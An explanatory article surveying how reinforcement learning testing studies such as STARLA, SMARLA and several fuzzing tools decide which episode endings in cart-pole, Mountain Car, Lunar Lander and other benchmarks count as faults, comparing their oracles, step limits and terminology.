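# Which episode endings count as faults when reinforcement learning agents are tested

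## How does an episode end, and what does a test campaign count?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Before people rely on an agent, testers run it many times in simulation and count the runs that end badly. They must first decide which endings are bad, and researchers have decided this differently even for very simple benchmarks.

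In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right along a track to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Suppose a tester runs a trained agent twice and both runs stop at step 90 with a reward of 90, the first because the pole tilted too far and the second because the cart left the track. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) would count only the second run as a fault, because it treats leaving the track as a safety violation and a fallen pole as normal behaviour. Other studies count both endings as faults.

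### Two small benchmarks

At every time step, the agent receives the state of its environment, a short list of numbers that describes the situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given a state. An episode is one run from an initial state to an ending. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe it as a finite sequence of state-action pairs that ends in a state where the agent can take no further action. The episode's total reward is the sum of the rewards from its steps. Training changes the policy to raise that total, whereas testers leave the policy unchanged and observe what the agent does.

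The standard version of cart-pole belongs to Gymnasium, an open-source library of simulated environments and the successor to an older library, OpenAI Gym. Its rules appear in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a reference page by the organisation that maintains the library. The state has four variables: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. There are two actions, a push to the left and a push to the right, always with the same force. All four variables start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the cart begins near the middle with the pole almost upright. The agent earns +1 for every step, including the last one. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed. (The limit was 200 steps in the first version, and Zolfagharian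 and colleagues test with 200.)

Neither of the first two limits marks a physical catastrophe in the simulation. A pole at 12 degrees is still far from lying flat. At 2.4 units, the centre of the cart reaches the edge of the display, but the simulator can report positions out to 4.8 units. Any drop or buffer at that edge is the tester's interpretation. The equations of motion therefore do not settle the argument over which ending is worse.

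In Mountain Car, the second benchmark, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the agent three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right, or do neither. The engine changes the car's velocity by at most 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025, so the car cannot drive straight up and has to roll back and forth to build up speed. The agent loses one point per step. The episode ends when the car reaches the flag at position 0.5, or after 200 steps. If the car hits the wall at the far left, position −1.2, it loses its speed and the episode continues. Zolfagharian and colleagues changed this rule for their tests so that reaching the left border ends the episode.

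A car that never left the valley floor and a car one step short of the flag both score −200 when time runs out.

### Termination and truncation

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways for an episode to stop. Termination depends on the state that the agent has reached, such as a fallen pole or a car at the flag. Truncation happens when an episode that could have continued reaches a time limit that someone has set. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* shows that the step limit sits in a wrapper, a separate layer around the environment that counts steps and issues its own signal. A tester can therefore change the limit without changing the physics or the reward.

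The endings of the two benchmarks sort as follows.

| Benchmark | What stops the episode | Signal | Result for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole leans more than 12 degrees | Termination | Balance lost |
| Cart-pole | Cart passes 2.4 units | Termination | Cart off the track |
| Cart-pole | 500 steps pass | Truncation | Best possible score |
| Mountain Car | Car reaches the flag | Termination | Goal reached |
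| Mountain Car | 200 steps pass | Truncation | Goal missed |

The termination and truncation signals show why an episode stopped, but not whether the outcome was good or bad. In cart-pole, termination is always a failure and truncation is the best possible outcome, while in Mountain Car the reverse is true. The Farama Foundation's *Env* reference page states that a terminal state can be positive or negative, and gives reaching a goal and walking into lava as examples. A rule that counts every termination as a failure would therefore produce sensible results in cart-pole but mark every success in Mountain Car as a failure.

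The designers of Gymnasium had a different purpose in mind when they separated the signals, namely correct training. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each state, meaning the total reward that the agent can still expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for a little less: the algorithm multiplies them by a discount factor, written γ, once for every step of delay. After each step the algorithm moves its old estimate towards a target y, built from the reward r just received and the estimated value v(s′) of the next state s′. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target for a task with no natural time limit:

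- y = r, if the environment itself ended the episode
- y = r + γ·v(s′), in all other cases, including a timeout

For an agent that could balance the pole forever in cart-pole with γ = 0.99, an upright, well-centred state is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the time limit ends an episode at step 500, the last step earns 1 point and the next state is still worth 100, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which matches the algorithm's existing estimate. If an episode ends because the pole passed 12 degrees, no reward can follow, so the value after the ending is zero and the target is 1.

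If a programmer treats the timeout as a termination, the upright pole at step 500 also gets a target of 1. The four state variables don't include the time, so the algorithm receives a target of 100 for an upright pole at step 300 and a target of 1 for the same state at step 500. Pardo and colleagues point out that such conflicting updates leave the algorithm with an inaccurate average of the two. They also tested the correct treatment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an agent with episodes of only 200 steps but kept estimating the value of the last state at each timeout, and the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps.

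The mistake was common. Older versions of Gym returned a single signal, "done", for every kind of ending and reported the reason separately, where many programmers overlooked it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a July 2022 check of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, in which only one tutorial handled the two endings correctly. From version 0.26 on, Gym returned two separate signals, and Gymnasium kept them.

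The line between the two is less firm than the table suggests, partly because a time limit can be part of the task. Towers and colleagues use the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line ends the task, a car that would crash just after crossing it has done nothing wrong, because the crash never happens. But if the finish is only where the experimenter stops watching, the agent should drive as though the race continued. Pardo and colleagues found that Hopper agents that could observe the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward at the end to gain distance, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had run for another second, but a tester who stops at the step limit records a clean run.

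The other complication is that the Gymnasium documentation defines truncation more loosely than Towers and colleagues, who define it by time alone. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot falling down as an example of termination and a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. The Foundation's account of the two signals explains that such a boundary physically restricts the experiment but isn't part of the task. Read literally, this guidance implies that a cart-pole episode would terminate when the pole tilts too far and be truncated when the cart goes out of bounds. But the cart-pole code signals termination in both cases. A comment in the Foundation's beginners' guide, *Basic Usage*, explains the cart-pole termination signal as "True if pole falls too far (agent failed)" and doesn't mention the cart.

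So the library's teaching material tends to treat the pole as the thing that can go wrong, the opposite of the choice Zolfagharian and colleagues made. This difference deserves little weight, because the documentation exists to help people train agents and its examples are not judgments about safety. But the examples do show that a tester cannot tell from the benchmark's own signals which endings count as faults.

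### The failure signal of 1983

The Gymnasium version goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their learning system got no reward for keeping the pole up and learned only from a failure signal, which it received when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit an end of the track.

Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, used the task again and gave the signal as a formula. It is −1 if |θ| > 12° or |h| > 2.4 m, and 0 otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle and h is the cart's position. Crossing either limit gives the same value, so the learner cannot tell from the signal which one was crossed. Anderson adds that any path through the state space is acceptable as long as it stays within both limits.

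Anderson's results are also an early example of failure counts that combine fallen poles with carts reaching the end of the track. In 500,000 time steps, random pushes failed about 40,000 times, a network with one layer failed about 27,000 times, and a network with two layers, which did learn to balance the pole, failed about 8,000 times.

This is only a partial precedent for counting both as faults today. Anderson needed a signal that would teach a system to avoid two regions, and a single −1 does that whether or not the two are equally harmful. Each of Anderson's trials also ran until the failure signal appeared or the trial reached 500,000 steps, so almost every trial ended in failure and the useful measure was how long it lasted. Cart-pole episodes now regularly end well because of the modern step limit, a practical convenience, so someone has to decide which endings count as passes.

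Gymnasium still offers the old scoring as an option, with 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step that terminates the episode. The two episodes that stopped at step 90 both score −1 under this option and 90 under the default, so a tester can't tell them apart by reward.

### Test cases, oracles and budgets

Software testing terms apply to agents with small changes. A test case is the input to one test run. For an agent, this is mainly the initial state, plus any environment settings the tester can vary, such as the weather in a driving simulator. The tester sets up the initial state, lets the agent act until the episode ends, and then applies a test oracle, the rule that marks the run as passed or failed.

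For cart-pole, the two oracles that matter most differ by a few symbols:

- The track-only definition fails an episode if |h| > 2.4.
- The either-limit definition fails an episode if |h| > 2.4 or |θ| > 12°.

In cart-pole, the termination signal is enough to apply the either-limit definition, because only crossing one of those limits terminates an episode. For the track-only definition, the tester has to read the cart's position from the final observation. This is easy because the simulator reports positions and angles up to twice their limits, so the final observation includes the value that crossed the limit.

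Under the track-only definition, the number of faults still depends on the angle limit, because the simulator stops at whichever limit the agent crosses first. If the pole passes 12 degrees at step 90 while the cart is rolling quickly towards the edge, the episode ends with the cart still on the track. It is not counted as a fault, although the cart might have left the track a few steps later if the simulation had continued.

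A testing campaign is a series of test runs within a fixed budget, and its result is a count or a rate of failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues measure the budget in executed episodes, on the grounds that simulation uses the most resources when the simulator is realistic. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm that starts from a set of existing episodes, recombines and alters them, and keeps the ones that look most likely to fail. The size of the budget therefore depends on whether the starting episodes are counted. In their cart-pole experiment, it was 5,441 episodes if the starting set was already available, for instance from a supplier who had run it, and 6,941 if the testers had to run those 1,500 episodes themselves.

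The usual baseline is random testing, in which the tester picks initial states at random, runs the agent from each one and applies the oracle to the resulting episode. A more sophisticated method is worth using only if it finds more failures in the same number of episodes. For this comparison, Zolfagharian and colleagues ran their search 20 times and drew 100 random samples, each the same size as the budget, from a pool of randomly generated episodes.

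An equal budget makes such a comparison fair only if both methods also use the same oracle. For the two episodes that stopped at step 90, the failure rate is 50 per cent under the track-only definition and 100 per cent under the either-limit definition. The choice of definition matters most when an agent's episodes often end early. The cart-pole agent in the STARLA experiments lasted 124 steps on average out of a possible 200, so many of its episodes must have ended at one limit or the other.

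### Faults and failures

Software engineers normally distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect in the thing under test, such as a wrong line of code. A failure is what an observer sees when the defect affects a run. One fault can cause many failures, or none if no test triggers it.

Zolfagharian and colleagues begin by distinguishing faults from failures. They define a fault as a problem in the agent's policy that may lead to a failure during execution. A few pages later, however, they use "functional fault" to mean an episode that contains a state in which some requirement does not hold, and the number of faults they report for a method is the number of such episodes it detected. An agent with one flaw, such as a slow drift to the right that it never corrects, could produce hundreds of these "faults" from slightly different starting positions. In this branch of the literature,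 it is safest to read "number of faults" as "number of failing episodes" unless the researchers explain how they grouped the episodes.

Other researchers working on the same benchmarks use "fault" in its older sense of a developer's mistake. For *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) went through 2,787 posts and code-repository entries to find the mistakes developers make when they build reinforcement learning agents. They then planted similar mistakes in the training of agents, including cart-pole agents, to see whether a given set of tests would detect them. Their faults include a badly chosen reward function and too few training episodes. They also recorded five cases in which developers had incorrectly set the signal for successful termination or timeout. In this sense, a programmer who confuses truncation with termination has introduced a fault before testing begins, and a cart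 that later rolls off the track is at most a symptom of it.

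## Why can leaving the track be a fault when dropping the pole is not?

In the STARLA study, Zolfagharian and colleagues define faults by the states an agent passes through, not by how the episode ends. A faulty state is one in which a defined requirement does not hold, regardless of the reward the agent has collected by then, and a functional fault is an episode that contains a faulty state. They note that a faulty state is often the last state of its episode, but their definition doesn't require this.

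Their other category, the reward fault, depends only on an episode's total reward, r′. An episode is a reward fault when r′ ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. An episode can be a functional fault, a reward fault, both or neither.

The researchers illustrate this with a self-driving car on a highway. The car gains a point for every time step above 60 miles per hour and loses a point for every step below. The run ends after 10 seconds or at a collision. The car must not hit obstacles, so a collision makes the run a functional fault. With the reward threshold τ set to 100, a run at a steady 25 miles per hour is a reward fault. If the simulator runs 20 steps per second, the slow car finishes with −200 points without hitting anything. A car that stays above 60 miles per hour for nine seconds and then crashes has about 180 points, well above the threshold, but its run is a functional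 fault.

Zolfagharian and colleagues count only functional faults, which they consider more critical than reward faults. They leave detecting reward faults to future work. In their driverless car examples, running a stop sign is a functional fault and arriving an hour late is a reward fault.

A cart-pole run can end early in two ways, when the cart leaves the track or when the pole falls, and the researchers had to decide which of these breaks a requirement. They had no such choice to make for the highway, where only a collision can end a run early.

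### The rule for cart-pole

They count an episode as a fault only if the cart leaves the track, regardless of the reward. An episode in which the pole falls passes, just like one in which it stays up for all 200 steps, because they regard the fall as "an expected behavior of the agent and thus a normal execution". They consider crossing the borders of the track a safety violation because it can cause damage.

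The meaning of "expected" is unclear here, but it probably means that a tester should tolerate a fallen pole as ordinary imperfection. If so, the distinction between the two endings rests entirely on the claim about damage. "Expected" could also mean that the benchmark's rules provide for a fallen pole, but they provide for the cart leaving the track too, so this reading would not distinguish the two endings.

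Under the researchers' scheme, an episode in which the pole falls may still be a reward fault, because ending early earns few points. They don't set a τ for cart-pole, since they don't count reward faults, but they use a reward of 70 as a threshold when searching for promising episodes. If τ were also 70, an episode would be a reward fault if the pole fell at step 60, but not if it fell at step 90. Neither episode would appear as a fault in the published counts.

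### A border that the standard Mountain Car does not have

Zolfagharian and colleagues had to change the Mountain Car benchmark to apply the same idea. In their version, an episode ends with the lowest possible reward when the car reaches the left border, and they count this ending as the functional fault. Zolfagharian's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), which includes the STARLA work, puts the border at −1.2 and describes crossing it as potentially leading to harm or damage.

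The standard version has only a wall at that point, and the simulator never lets the position go below −1.2, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. The foundation's page for the older Gym library describes the same wall. An oracle that checked for cars beyond the left border would therefore never find one in the standard version, however badly the agent drove.

Hitting the wall can even help the agent, because it leaves the car high on the left-hand hill. In the documentation's formula, each step changes the velocity by 0.001 in the direction of the engine, minus 0.0025 × cos(3x), where x is the position. The following estimate treats the steps as continuous motion and measures energy per unit of mass:

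- An engine that pushes right all the way from −1.2 to the flag at 0.5 supplies 0.001 × 1.7 = 0.0017.
- The net climb between those two points costs (0.0025 / 3) × (sin 1.5 − sin(−3.6)), or about 0.0005.

The engine supplies more than three times the energy the climb requires, so a car at rest at the left wall can reach the flag in a single run. Driving up the left hill to −1.2 can therefore be the first step to success in the standard benchmark, but it counts as a fault in the custom one.

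The researchers acknowledge inventing this hazard. In *SMARLA*, a follow-up about a monitor that predicts safety violations while an agent is running, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) write that they simulate a violation by treating the crossing as irrecoverable and potentially damaging to the car. The reward for crossing is −200. Some penalty is necessary once the border ends the episode. The agent loses a point per step, so without a penalty it could drive off the left side at step 40, lose only 40 points and do better than by reaching the flag at step 100.

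A car that runs out of time before reaching the flag has failed at its task but has not committed a functional fault. In both Mountain Car and cart-pole, therefore, leaving the permitted area is a fault but failing at the task is not. The table below applies the definitions to particular episodes, with τ set to the reward thresholds used in STARLA's search, 70 in cart-pole and −180 in Mountain Car.

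| Episode | Total reward | Functional fault? | Reward fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart leaves the track at step 90 | 90 | Yes | No |
| Pole falls at step 90 | 90 | No | No |
| Pole falls at step 60 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Pole stays up for 200 steps | 200 | No | No |
| Car crosses the left border | −200 | Yes | Yes |
| Car runs out of time | −200 | No | Yes |
| Car reaches the flag at step 112 | −112 | No | No |

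### Is a fallen pole only poor performance?

The main argument for the rule is that harm differs from poor performance, and a tester usually has good reason to count them separately. A warehouse robot that works too slowly costs its owner money, while one that drives off a loading dock may destroy itself or injure someone. If the tester adds slow runs and accidents together, nobody can tell from the total how often the robot does damage. Slow runs may also be much more common than accidents, in which case they would make up most of the total.

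The monitoring work suggests a second argument. A monitor is useful only if something safe can be done when it raises the alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention handing control to a human driver or applying emergency brakes. In their cart-pole experiment, the most cautious version of the monitor raised the alarm at step 41 on average, about 104 steps before the cart would cross the border. The obvious emergency measure is to stop the cart, which will probably make the pole fall. That stop would be a failure under the either-limit definition but a success under the track-only definition, and most people would also see it as a success if a machine shut down before it reached a drop.

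The most direct objection is that keeping the pole up is the task. The Farama Foundation says the reward is +1 per step because the goal is to keep the pole upright for as long as possible. Zolfagharian and colleagues also describe the goal as balancing the pole, as do Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In the latter's experiments, the task fails if either the pole or the cart passes its limit. The STARLA definition of a faulty state covers any defined requirement, not only safety requirements. If "balance the pole" is a requirement, an episode in which the pole falls is a functional fault by the researchers' own definition. The term "functional fault" also fits dropping the pole better than leaving the track, because in software engineering a functional requirement describes what a system is supposed to do, and the cart is supposed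 to balance a pole.

The best answer is that the definition covers only defined requirements, and the tester decides which ones to define. For cart-pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues defined one, that the cart must stay on the track. Their rule is therefore consistent, but the general definition doesn't support choosing that requirement over another. A tester who instead required the pole to stay up and let the cart go anywhere could use the same definition unchanged.

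The SMARLA paper uses a narrower definition that answers most of this objection. Zolfagharian and colleagues replace "faulty state" with "unsafe state", which they define as a state that violates at least one defined *safety* requirement and may lead to damage or harm. An episode that contains one is an unsafe episode, and the reward fault no longer appears. The cart-pole rule is unchanged. Balancing the pole is plainly a requirement, but showing that it is a safety requirement takes further argument. The new labels are also easier to defend. The researchers label every episode without a violation "safe", and one can call a fallen pole safe without suggesting that the agent did its job. It is much harder to call the same episode free of functional faults. Zolfagharian still uses "faulty state" in the STARLA chapter of the 2024 thesis.

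A second objection concerns the damage, and it still applies after the change of wording. Neither ending damages anything in the simulation, so the claim that one of them would must refer to a real machine that the benchmark represents. If that machine is a cart on a raised track with a light rod on top, going over the edge could wreck it, while dropping the rod does no harm. If the pole stands for a person on a self-balancing scooter, the fall injures the rider, and the edge of the track may be only the end of a car park. With a rod on top and buffers at both ends of the track, perhaps neither ending matters. Zolfagharian and colleagues don't describe the machine they have in mind for cart-pole.

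In the researchers' defence, any safety requirement for a toy benchmark has to come from an imagined machine, and the either-limit definition has the same weakness if someone presents it as a measure of safety. They also chose cart-pole, which they call an artificial benchmark, to try out a search method. For that, they needed a kind of failure that cannot be identified from the reward alone, as they expect of real safety violations. Track exits qualify, because a search that looked only for low rewards could not distinguish them from falls at the same step.

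This seems a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't fully support the rule as worded. It justifies testing for track exits and, on a machine where running off the edge is dangerous, requiring the agent to avoid them for safety. It doesn't show that dropping the pole is normal behaviour for an agent whose only task is to keep the pole up.

### What rule R1 describes

Zolfagharian and colleagues also wanted to know under what conditions the agent fails, so they had a program learn rules that separate faulty episodes from the rest. One rule, R1, shows how the fault relates to the task.

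The program first groups similar states, because the cart-pole data contain about 250,000 different ones. It groups them by the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total reward it can still collect if it takes a particular action now. Each cart-pole state has two Q-values, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. The program divides each Q-value by a number d and rounds up. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 41.2 and 40.7 and a state with 41.9 and 40.3 both become (42, 41), so they go into the same group. The researchers call each group an abstract state, and with d = 1 they got 1,035 of them.

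They then described each episode by a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states occurred in it. They trained decision trees on these lists, using equal numbers of faulty and non-faulty episodes. A decision tree classifies an episode through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through the tree is a rule. In the median cart-pole run, about 99 per cent of the episodes that the rules marked as faulty were faulty, and the rules caught about 99 per cent of the faulty episodes.

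R1 marks an episode as faulty if abstract states 12 and 23 both occur in it and abstract state 5 does not. To find out what this means physically, the researchers looked up the real states in each group and took the median position, velocity and angle:

- In abstract states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right-hand edge and the pole leans strongly to the right.
- In abstract state 5, the cart is to the right of the centre but still has room, and the pole leans only a little.

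When the pole leans right, the cart can only save it by moving right, back underneath it. If the agent starts with enough track left, it catches the pole and the episode continues. If it starts near the right edge with the pole already far over, the cart leaves the track before the pole is upright. The researchers write that in this position the agent "has no choice but to push the cart to the right".

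But cart-pole has two actions, and the agent could push left. The pole would then tip further to the right. If it passed 12 degrees before the cart reached the edge, the episode would end with the cart still on the track, and the oracle would pass it. The agent has no choice only if dropping the pole is out of the question, and that is the requirement the oracle leaves out. In explaining the fault, then, Zolfagharian and colleagues take for granted that the agent must keep the pole up, whereas in counting faults they do not. (Whether the agent could have avoided the position altogether, by acting earlier, is a separate matter.)

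R1 alone can't prove this account of events. The lists record which abstract states occurred but not their order, and a median can hide a lot of variation, although the researchers report that states within a group were physically similar. The SMARLA experiments provide better evidence because Zolfagharian and colleagues followed individual episodes of another cart-pole agent step by step. In an episode that ended in a violation, the pole leaned right and the cart moved right to recover it between steps 40 and 50, and the predicted risk of a violation rose. In a safe episode, the pole began to lean right at about step 60, and the agent responded at once and caught it within a much shorter distance. Both agents therefore went wrong while making a late or long attempt to do what they had learned to do.

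### What an agent gains by dropping the pole

If, from R1's position, pushing left would drop the pole in three steps and pushing right would keep it up for eight steps until the cart crossed the border, pushing right would earn five more points. The training reward would then favour the episode that the oracle counts as a fault over the one that it passes.

Zolfagharian and colleagues note that their fault counts are relatively high because the reward function does not help to prevent this type of fault, and that the cart-pole reward simply stops increasing when the cart crosses the border. Taken literally, the first remark is too strong. An agent whose cart leaves the track at step 90 loses the 110 points it could still have earned, so it does have a reason to stay on the track. But the standard reward includes no extra penalty for leaving. The agent loses as much by crossing the border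 as by dropping the pole at the same moment, and when both are close it will prefer whichever comes later. The remark also fits the custom Mountain Car poorly, because there the researchers gave the fault the lowest possible reward.

The mismatch also affects the search for faults. One of STARLA's three guides steers it towards episodes with low rewards. In cart-pole, those are the shortest episodes, and the very shortest are probably falls, since the pole can tip over long before the cart has covered 2.4 units. This guide alone would therefore lead the search towards many episodes that the oracle passes. The second guide is a model that predicts the probability of a functional fault from the abstract states in an episode, and it can separate short falls from exits. (The third looks for episodes in which the agent was unsure which action to take.)

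If only leaving the track counts as a fault, a worse agent can have fewer faults than a better one. An agent that always pushes left will tip the pole over within a few steps, while the cart is still far from the edge, so it will never commit a functional fault. An agent that balances well but drifts slowly to one side could fail most of its tests. More generally, the longer an agent keeps the pole up, the more time the cart has to reach the edge.

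Better balancing need not mean more exits. The STARLA agent, which averaged 124 steps, left the track in about a third of randomly generated episodes. The SMARLA agent, which had trained for longer, averaged 193 steps and left the track in 99 of 1,000 episodes. These are only two agents from two experiments, but the comparison suggests that training can improve balance and position together. Any tester would also notice from the average reward that the agent that always pushes left is useless. Zolfagharian and colleagues report average rewards, and they would also catch such an agent with their reward-fault category if they counted reward faults.

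The problem is more serious when developers use the faults to improve an agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues propose retraining agents on the faulty episodes, and using rules such as R1 during operation to block actions that lead to a violation. From the episodes behind R1, an agent could learn to correct the pole earlier and stay near the middle of the track, or to let the pole fall whenever the edge is close. Both would reduce the number of functional faults. A run-time guard that forbids the push to the right near the edge would produce the second behaviour directly, since the only other action is a push to the left. This may be what the operator wants for a cart beside a real drop, but on the self-balancing scooter it would throw the rider off to keep the machine inside the car park.

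## How do other test designers classify the same endings?

Three other research groups have tested cart-pole agents with the either-limit definition, so they count a fallen pole as a failure, whereas the STARLA researchers regard it as normal execution. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, re-implemented a fuzzer for agents, a program that generates many initial states, alters them at random and looks for ones that make the agent fail. In their cart-pole tests, the policy fails if either the angle of the pole or the position of the cart exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues, whose method gives priority to the most difficult initial states, apply the same rule and also use the term "failure". He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, present a testing tool called Delta that uses the same two limits, but they call crossing either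 one a "safety violation or catastrophic failure".

Testers of Mountain Car disagree even more. In the STARLA study, crossing the left border is a fault, but running out of time is not. Lin and colleagues fail any car that hasn't reached the flag within 200 steps, as do He and colleagues, and neither group's rules mention the left border. Two more studies classify endings the same way. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five fuzzing methods with random testing, and *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for running tests on agents.

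| Study | Environment | Endings that fail | Endings that pass | Step limit | Word used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Cart-pole | Cart leaves the track | Pole falls; limit reached | 200 | Functional fault, safety violation |
| Mazouni and Gotlieb | Cart-pole | Cart leaves the track; pole falls | Limit reached | 400 | Failure, fault |
| Lin and colleagues | Cart-pole | Cart leaves the track; pole falls | Limit reached | 500 | Failure |
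| He and colleagues | Cart-pole | Cart leaves the track; pole falls | Limit reached | 500 | Safety violation |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Mountain Car (custom) | Car crosses the left border | Flag reached; limit reached | 200 | Functional fault |
| Lin and colleagues | Mountain Car | Limit reached | Flag reached | 200 | Failure |
| He and colleagues | Mountain Car | Limit reached | Flag reached | 200 | Safety violation |
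| Kang and colleagues | Mountain Car | Limit reached | Flag reached | 200 | Crash |
| Gross and colleagues | Mountain Car | Limit reached | Flag reached | 200 | Failure to solve the problem |

Suppose one car rolls up to the left border, turns round and reaches the flag at step 150, while another stays in the valley for 200 steps. The other four studies would pass the first car and fail the second. STARLA would end the first car's run at the left border and count it as a fault, but would pass the second car.

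Fuzzing began as a way of testing ordinary software, where a "crash" means that a program stops working. When Kang and colleagues report a crash in Mountain Car, they mean that the car did not reach the goal in time, not that it collided with anything.

In cart-pole, a run passes if it lasts until the step limit, so the choice of limit affects which runs count as failures. If the pole falls at step 450, Lin and colleagues record a failure, as do He and colleagues. Mazouni and Gotlieb would have passed the run at step 400, a limit that matches neither version of the benchmark. If the cart leaves the track at step 300, all three groups record a failure. The STARLA study, the one designed to catch carts leaving the track, would miss this failure because its episodes stop at step 200.

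Even studies that use the same oracle and step limit may start their tests from different positions. Lin and colleagues let the cart start up to 0.9 units from the centre, 18 times as far as the standard benchmark does, which can leave it much less track on one side.

### Tasks with more ways to go wrong

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a pad. Mazouni and Gotlieb record a failure if the lander crashes into the ground or moves outside the visible area. Gross and colleagues use almost the same rule. Lin and colleagues are stricter. Their lander succeeds if it lands safely on the pad, and they give landing outside the pad as an example of a crash, so a gentle landing beside the pad would fail only under their definition. The Gimitest paper is not entirely clear. It shows a recorded "failure" and suggests describing it as a spacecraft that landed on the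 left side of the pad. That lander may also have crashed, but landing there wouldn't be a failure under the rule Gross and colleagues state.

None of these rules mentions a lander that hovers until time runs out. Mazouni and Gotlieb stop each run after 1,000 steps, and a hovering lander would pass because it has neither crashed nor left the view. Lin and colleagues describe a crash as failure and a safe landing as success, so hovering is neither. Well-trained agents may never do this, but a tester applying either rule to a weak agent would have to decide how to classify hovering.

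Taxi, a small grid world in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, has a similar gap. Mazouni and Gotlieb count a fault when the taxi hits something or tries an invalid action, such as dropping off a passenger when the taxi is empty. A taxi that drives around for 200 steps without delivering anyone has done neither, so it would pass. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, Kang and colleagues instead count a car that hasn't reached its destination within 200 steps as a crash, just like a car that hits something.

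In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum up to a target height. It loses a point per step until the pendulum reaches that height or 500 steps have passed. He et al. call a total reward below −100 "unsatisfactory" and include it among their safety violations. An episode in which the pendulum reaches the target after 105 steps therefore counts as a safety violation, even though the agent completed the task almost 400 steps before the limit.

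This is especially awkward for Delta, which is meant to find two kinds of problem. He and colleagues separate safety-critical failures, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, from "optimality issues", such as a robotic arm using more energy than it needs. To find optimality issues, they train a second agent, the challenger, on recordings of the agent under test, and report a bug whenever the challenger earns a higher reward from the same initial state. If the tested agent needs 95 steps to swing up the pendulum and the challenger needs 94, the tool reports an optimality issue. If the tested agent needs 105 steps, the safety oracle reports a violation. In both cases the agent is slow, which seems much closer to wasting energy than to hitting an obstacle.

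Most definitions for walking robots count a fall as a failure. In Hopper and its two-legged relative Walker2D, He and colleagues count any state that the environment labels "unhealthy", such as falling or exceeding joint limits. Kang and colleagues record a crash if the robot in BipedalWalker falls within 300 steps. Lin and colleagues watch a simulated humanoid for 1,000 steps and fail it if it falls. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict which tests will fail. They apply the same rule to a humanoid but watch for only 300 steps, so a robot that falls at step 600 would fail in Lin and colleagues' study and pass in theirs. Counting a fall as harm is easier to defend here than in cart-pole, because the machine itself hits the ground.

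Xu and colleagues also test two driving tasks. In DonkeyCar, a run fails when the car leaves the road, which is the closest equivalent to STARLA's track-only definition. In the parking task, a run fails if the car hits something or doesn't park. This task comes from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), where an episode ends when the car parks correctly, hits a parked vehicle or runs out of time. During training, the agent receives a large penalty for a collision but no such penalty for running out of time. The label for testing records only whether the agent failed at the task, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. STARLA's cart-pole differs because its test result separates two endings that the reward treats alike.

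In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) use four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. They place an agent in a given game state and record a failure if the game ends within the first ten steps, so an agent that loses at step 11 passes.

| Study | Environment | Endings that fail | Endings that pass | Step limit | Word used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
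| Mazouni and Gotlieb | Lunar Lander | Crash; leaving the view | Any other ending | 1,000 | Failure |
| Gross and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Crash; leaving the view | Any other ending | – | Failure, fault |
| Lin and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Crash, including landing off the pad | Safe landing on the pad | – | Failure |
| Mazouni and Gotlieb | Taxi | Invalid action; collision | Any other ending | 200 | Fault |
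| He and colleagues | Acrobot | Total reward below −100 | Total reward of −100 or better | 500 | Safety violation |
| He and colleagues | Hopper, Walker2D | "Unhealthy" state | Limit reached | 1,000 | Safety violation |
| Kang and colleagues | BipedalWalker | Fall | No fall before the limit | 300 | Crash |
| Lin and colleagues | Humanoid | Fall | Limit reached | 1,000 | Failure |
| Xu and colleagues | Humanoid | Fall | Limit reached | 300 | Failure |
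| Kang and colleagues | CARLA | Collision; destination not reached | Arrival without a collision | 200 | Crash |
| Xu and colleagues | Parking | Collision; not parked | Parked | – | Failure |
| Xu and colleagues | DonkeyCar | Car leaves the road | Car stays on the road | – | Failure |
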